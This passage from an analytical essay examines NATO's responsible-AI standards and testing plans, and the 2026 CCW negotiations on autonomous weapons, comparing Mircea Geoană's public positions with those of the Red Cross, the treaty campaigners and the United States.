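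The board has no stated power to reject a weapon. NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard once it exists, and their project leaders assess themselves against the principles. National governments "may choose" to use the board's tools. The firmer obligation therefore falls on NATO's bodies, whose AI pilot projects in 2022 were in areas such as cyber defence, climate change and image analysis, rather than on the member governments, which own the armed drones. NATO also instructed the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

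The board began work on the certification standard on 7 February 2023, and NATO expected it to be ready by the end of that year. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a May 2024 presentation by an adviser at NATO headquarters, still listed turning the principles into standards among the board's tasks and mentioned no finished standard. NATO does not appear to have published one since.

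However, a Pentagon official told a conference that his team had developed a version of its own toolkit with NATO and matched it to NATO's principles, according to Breaking Defense. The board has therefore produced something that armies can use, but that version is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it addresses who approves a strike.

### Testing in a hurry

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, two months before Geoană left office. It kept the six principles unchanged and paid most attention to generative AI, which it wanted to use "as soon as possible". It also listed accountability when people and machines work together among the issues that "merit NATO's attention", even though its members had supposedly settled this in 2021.

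The useful change was in testing, because a working test system would do more to protect people from drones than another statement of values. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) compared the summaries of the old and new strategies and found that brief suggestions about testing had become much more detailed. In 2021, NATO wrote that national test centres "could support" its work. The update called for the main elements of an Alliance-wide testing system, with facilities able to determine whether an AI application is safe and consistent with NATO's principles.

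A year later, on 25 June 2025, the members' leaders endorsed NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), which aims to get new technology from an identified need into their armed forces within 24 months in most cases. Testing and integration together should generally take no more than 12 of those months. The leaders accepted "some acquisition and procedural risks" to move faster, and repeated that international law and the Principles of Responsible Use still apply. The members themselves are responsible for carrying out the plan.

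The risks they accepted are mainly buying the wrong thing or skipping a step in procurement, and nobody proposed accepting more civilian deaths. The plan also promises permanent test ranges and trials in real-world conditions, which the drone needs. But twelve months of testing covers only one harvest and one winter, and engineers will spend part of that time fitting the drone to the army's radios and vehicles. If the software starts mistaking combine harvesters for armoured vehicles in August, the engineers may not have another harvest in which to test a fix.

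Products that pass through NATO's trials can earn an "Innovation Badge", which shows other members that somebody has tested them, and NATO wants countries to recognise one another's certification more quickly. This will save small armies a lot of money. It could also lead a commander to trust a badge that a drone earned in another country, where the tractors looked different and most of the armoured vehicles on the test range were targets.

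## How does his position compare with the UN debate and the case for a treaty?

Nearly every government in the UN debate accepts that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people must answer for what these weapons do, and Geoană said much the same. Governments disagree about whether they need a binding treaty, and there is no known statement by Geoană on that question. NATO's members are on both sides, so the alliance could not have taken a position for him.

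### Twelve years of talks

The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose parties ban or restrict particular weapons by adding protocols. They have added five, including one on blinding lasers, and agreed the latest in 2003. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts first met informally to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, and the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016.

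In 2023 the parties told this group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair turned the discussions into a draft. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

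The UN General Assembly cannot impose a treaty, but its votes show how many governments want something that a few are blocking. Its first resolution on these weapons, in December 2023, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The 2024 resolution led to informal consultations in New York, which were also open to countries outside the CCW. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Nine countries abstained and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution.

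Secretary-General António Guterres asked states in 2023 to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. In August 2026, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), renewed the appeal and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September, including a text that describes what these weapons are. The 128 governments that accepted this text have very different aims, so "Consensus Without Agreement?", the subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is a reasonable question.

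Counts of the treaty's supporters vary widely because they measure different things. The 163 countries voted for "an instrument", which could be voluntary. Løvold says 130 have signalled support for a new treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count during the November conference. That count is probably the most useful, since it concerns a binding text and the meeting that had to decide on one.

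### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with two ambitious proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of the year. They left the negotiators to decide the prohibitions (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

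Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, so delegates met informally all week. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the dispute was about the European Union's right to speak (quoted in Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*).

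*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and the article is openly partisan, but Rauf reports the same final wording.

| When | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate and complete a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
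| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 draft, and its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries that wanted a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

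The verb "elaborate" is less of a setback than it sounds, because it has led to a binding treaty before. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's urging, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it produced one. However, the mandate for the weapons talks mentions only an "instrument", not a convention. The Swiss foreign ministry said states would settle the instrument's legal form at the end of the talks, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). Since they must do so by consensus, Russia or the United States can wait until 2028 and then refuse a protocol.

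The new mandate goes further than the one from 2023 because it requires the expert group to draft an instrument, rather than only formulate elements of one. During the week somebody proposed going back to "consider and formulate", but the conference did not adopt the proposal.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, welcomed it as a significant step forward. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said diplomats were "very slow". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained of a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

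Løvold concludes that countries serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. The usual model is the Oslo Process, in which Norway and other governments left the same forum and wrote the 2008 ban on cluster munitions without the major military powers. Rauf expects the treaty's supporters to assess the next two years before taking that step. Waiting seems better, because a treaty without Russia and the United States would be easier to write but would not bind two of the countries it most needs to bind.

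### What the treaty's supporters want

Since 2021 the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. Under its proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present. There would be limits on time, area and number of strikes, and a person would have to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene. Stop Killer Robots wants similar rules, with a ban on weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and binding obligations for the others.

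Neither would necessarily ban the drone that looks for armoured vehicles, because its targets are vehicles. The Red Cross's restrictions would forbid the flight over farmland, because there are civilian vehicles in the same square as the armoured ones. An army might still lawfully send the same drone over an empty stretch of desert for twenty minutes, with an operator ready to call it back. The campaign's proposal would not abolish every machine that picks its own target.

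The ban on targeting people is based on the argument from dignity. If software kills a man because his outline and movements match a profile, nobody has considered whether he in particular should die, and he has no one to surrender to. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, argues for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The objection would apply even if every person the machine killed were a lawful target, so better software doesn't answer it.

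Critics rightly reply that a shell doesn't consider its victims either, but a gunner, or somebody directing the gunner, chose where to send it. A landmine is a closer comparison because its victim sets it off, and most countries have banned anti-personnel mines. The argument is persuasive when the targets are people, but fairly weak when they are empty vehicles or incoming missiles.

The second argument is a factual one, that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. A commander can't weigh the expected harm to civilians if she doesn't know what the weapon will do, and the drone over farmland becomes much less reliable when most of the real targets leave. Two opposing armies' machines could also react to each other in ways that neither army tested. Limits on time and area address this problem directly because they reduce how much can change between launch and strike.

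A treaty would also help with accountability. It is hard to prove what a commander had in mind about a bus she never saw. But if the law allowed a drone to hunt for only thirty minutes and she sent it for six hours, an investigator would need only the flight record to show a breach. Her criminal guilt for the deaths would still be hard to prove, but she could no longer say there was no clear rule.

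### The replies

The United States and Russia prefer voluntary guidelines. Opponents of a treaty generally argue that existing law is enough because it already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whether a person or a machine picks the target. In their view, a new treaty would either repeat that law or ban weapons that an army could otherwise use lawfully.

This is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons operate in a legal vacuum. It is less convincing on questions existing law leaves open, such as whether "the attack" means the launch or each missile. Governments that really agree about what the law requires would lose little by writing it into a binding treaty. If they don't agree, existing law doesn't do what its defenders claim.

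Another reply is that autonomy may protect civilians. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that such technology could improve target identification and let weapons disable themselves when no longer needed. Palmer Luckey, founder of the American weapons company Anduril, has argued that there is no moral high ground in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from Russian armour.

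He is right about the landmine. An artillery barrage over the square of farmland would probably also kill more civilians than the drone. But the fairest comparison is with the same drone under an operator who approves each strike, and the treaty's supporters don't object to software that helps a person aim. Luckey's argument is stronger when the enemy is jamming the radio link, because the commander may then have to choose between an autonomous drone, a barrage and no attack.

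The most difficult objection for the campaign is that rivals would ignore a ban. Inspectors can look for a chemical weapons plant, but a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may differ only in software, which an army can change overnight. War also puts pressure on countries that meant to comply. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all NATO members that border Russia, have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they fear a Russian attack.

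Supporters can answer that a treaty would still influence what companies sell and what allies share, and would make violations easier to name. These benefits are real but modest for a country under attack. The ban with the best moral case is also likely to be among the hardest to keep, because drones that hunt soldiers are useful to both sides in Ukraine.

### NATO's members on both sides

Belgium, a founding member of NATO and one of the seven sponsors, warned before the conference that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW. Norway, another founding NATO member, called for a strong mandate to negotiate "prohibitions and regulations".

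Stanciuc reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain and Turkey had resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Britain's own AI principles require human control, so a government can evidently accept a strict standard for its own forces and still reject a treaty that would impose one.

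All these governments had accepted the 2022 autonomy plan, which names the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject. They could accept it because it doesn't commit them to any particular result there. If the treaty's supporters leave the CCW, Belgium and Norway may end up with rules that the United States rejects. NATO has managed such differences between allies before. Many of its members joined the cluster munitions ban while the United States stayed out, and the ban includes a clause that allows joint operations with countries that have not joined.

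### Geoană's record beside these positions

The table compares what Geoană said in public with the two clearest positions in Geneva. "Silent" means no public statement by him on the point was found, and does not imply that he supports or opposes it.

| Question | Geoană | Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is existing law enough? | Committed NATO to humanitarian law; silent on whether autonomous weapons need more | No | Yes, perhaps with voluntary guidelines |
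| What do people owe? | Accountability, and a way to shut a system down; silent on who must approve a strike | Meaningful human control | Appropriate human judgment |
| Should there be a binding treaty? | Silent | Yes | No |
| Who should write the rules? | NATO should set standards and help shape global rules | States, in a binding treaty | Each government for its own forces |

Both supporters and opponents of a treaty could have accepted what Geoană said about existing law. The Red Cross also starts from humanitarian law, then argues that it needs additions. His 2020 call for international norms that don't stifle innovation is equally broad, since a norm can be a treaty, a guideline or a habit. Treaty campaigners could cite his support for norms, and American diplomats could cite his concern for innovation.

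Geoană's promise of accountability is compatible with the campaign's demands but much less specific. The Red Cross wants limits that apply before and during an attack, while accountability can begin after one. In his Chicago remark about arms control, he was talking about China and did not name any weapon that a treaty should cover.

He differs most visibly from the campaign on who should write the rules. He wanted global rules to reflect NATO's values rather than its opponents'. But in Geneva, Russia has the same veto as Belgium, and six of the seven sponsors of the treaty talks are outside NATO. Governments' positions on this subject also don't follow the divide he described in the wider contest, with democracies on one side and Russia and China on the other. In October 2026 the United States voted with Russia and against most of its own allies. China has said since 2018 that it would support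 a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, although it defines them so narrowly that few weapons would qualify.

Geoană made his remarks about values years before that vote, when Washington still supported the General Assembly's resolutions. He also never claimed that all democracies would agree about autonomous weapons.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

In 2026 an AI-guided drone, presumably Russian, reportedly killed three people in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region. By October, Løvold was citing reports that linked civilian deaths in Ukraine to autonomous weapons. According to ABC News, activists say drones able to strike independently have appeared in only a few cases so far.

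The term "AI-guided" does not establish that this drone was an autonomous weapon as defined here. On many drones, an operator chooses the target on a screen and software steers the last stretch, so that the drone still hits if jamming cuts the link. Those drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person selected the target. Other drones search an area and select targets without an operator.

If an operator chose the target in Zaporizhzhia, every position leads to an ordinary inquiry into his decision and his orders, with Russia answerable as a state. The bans the Red Cross wants would not have covered the weapon.

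If the software chose the target, existing law and the Red Cross's proposal would treat the attack differently. Under existing law, Russia would still be responsible for an unlawful attack, but a prosecutor would have to show what the commander knew about the drone and where she sent it. Under the Red Cross's proposal, using a drone that targets people would be illegal, so whoever sent it would have broken the rule by launching it. If the drone was targeting vehicles, the investigator would ask whether civilians were nearby and whether anybody could have called it off. The proposed rules would bind Russia only if it had joined the treaty, and in November it would not accept the word "negotiate".

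NATO's principles don't bind Russia. If a NATO member's drone had done the same thing, Geoană's standard would require someone to answer for the deaths, though he never said who. Being able to shut the drone down would have helped only if someone had noticed the mistake before the drone struck and still had a link to it.
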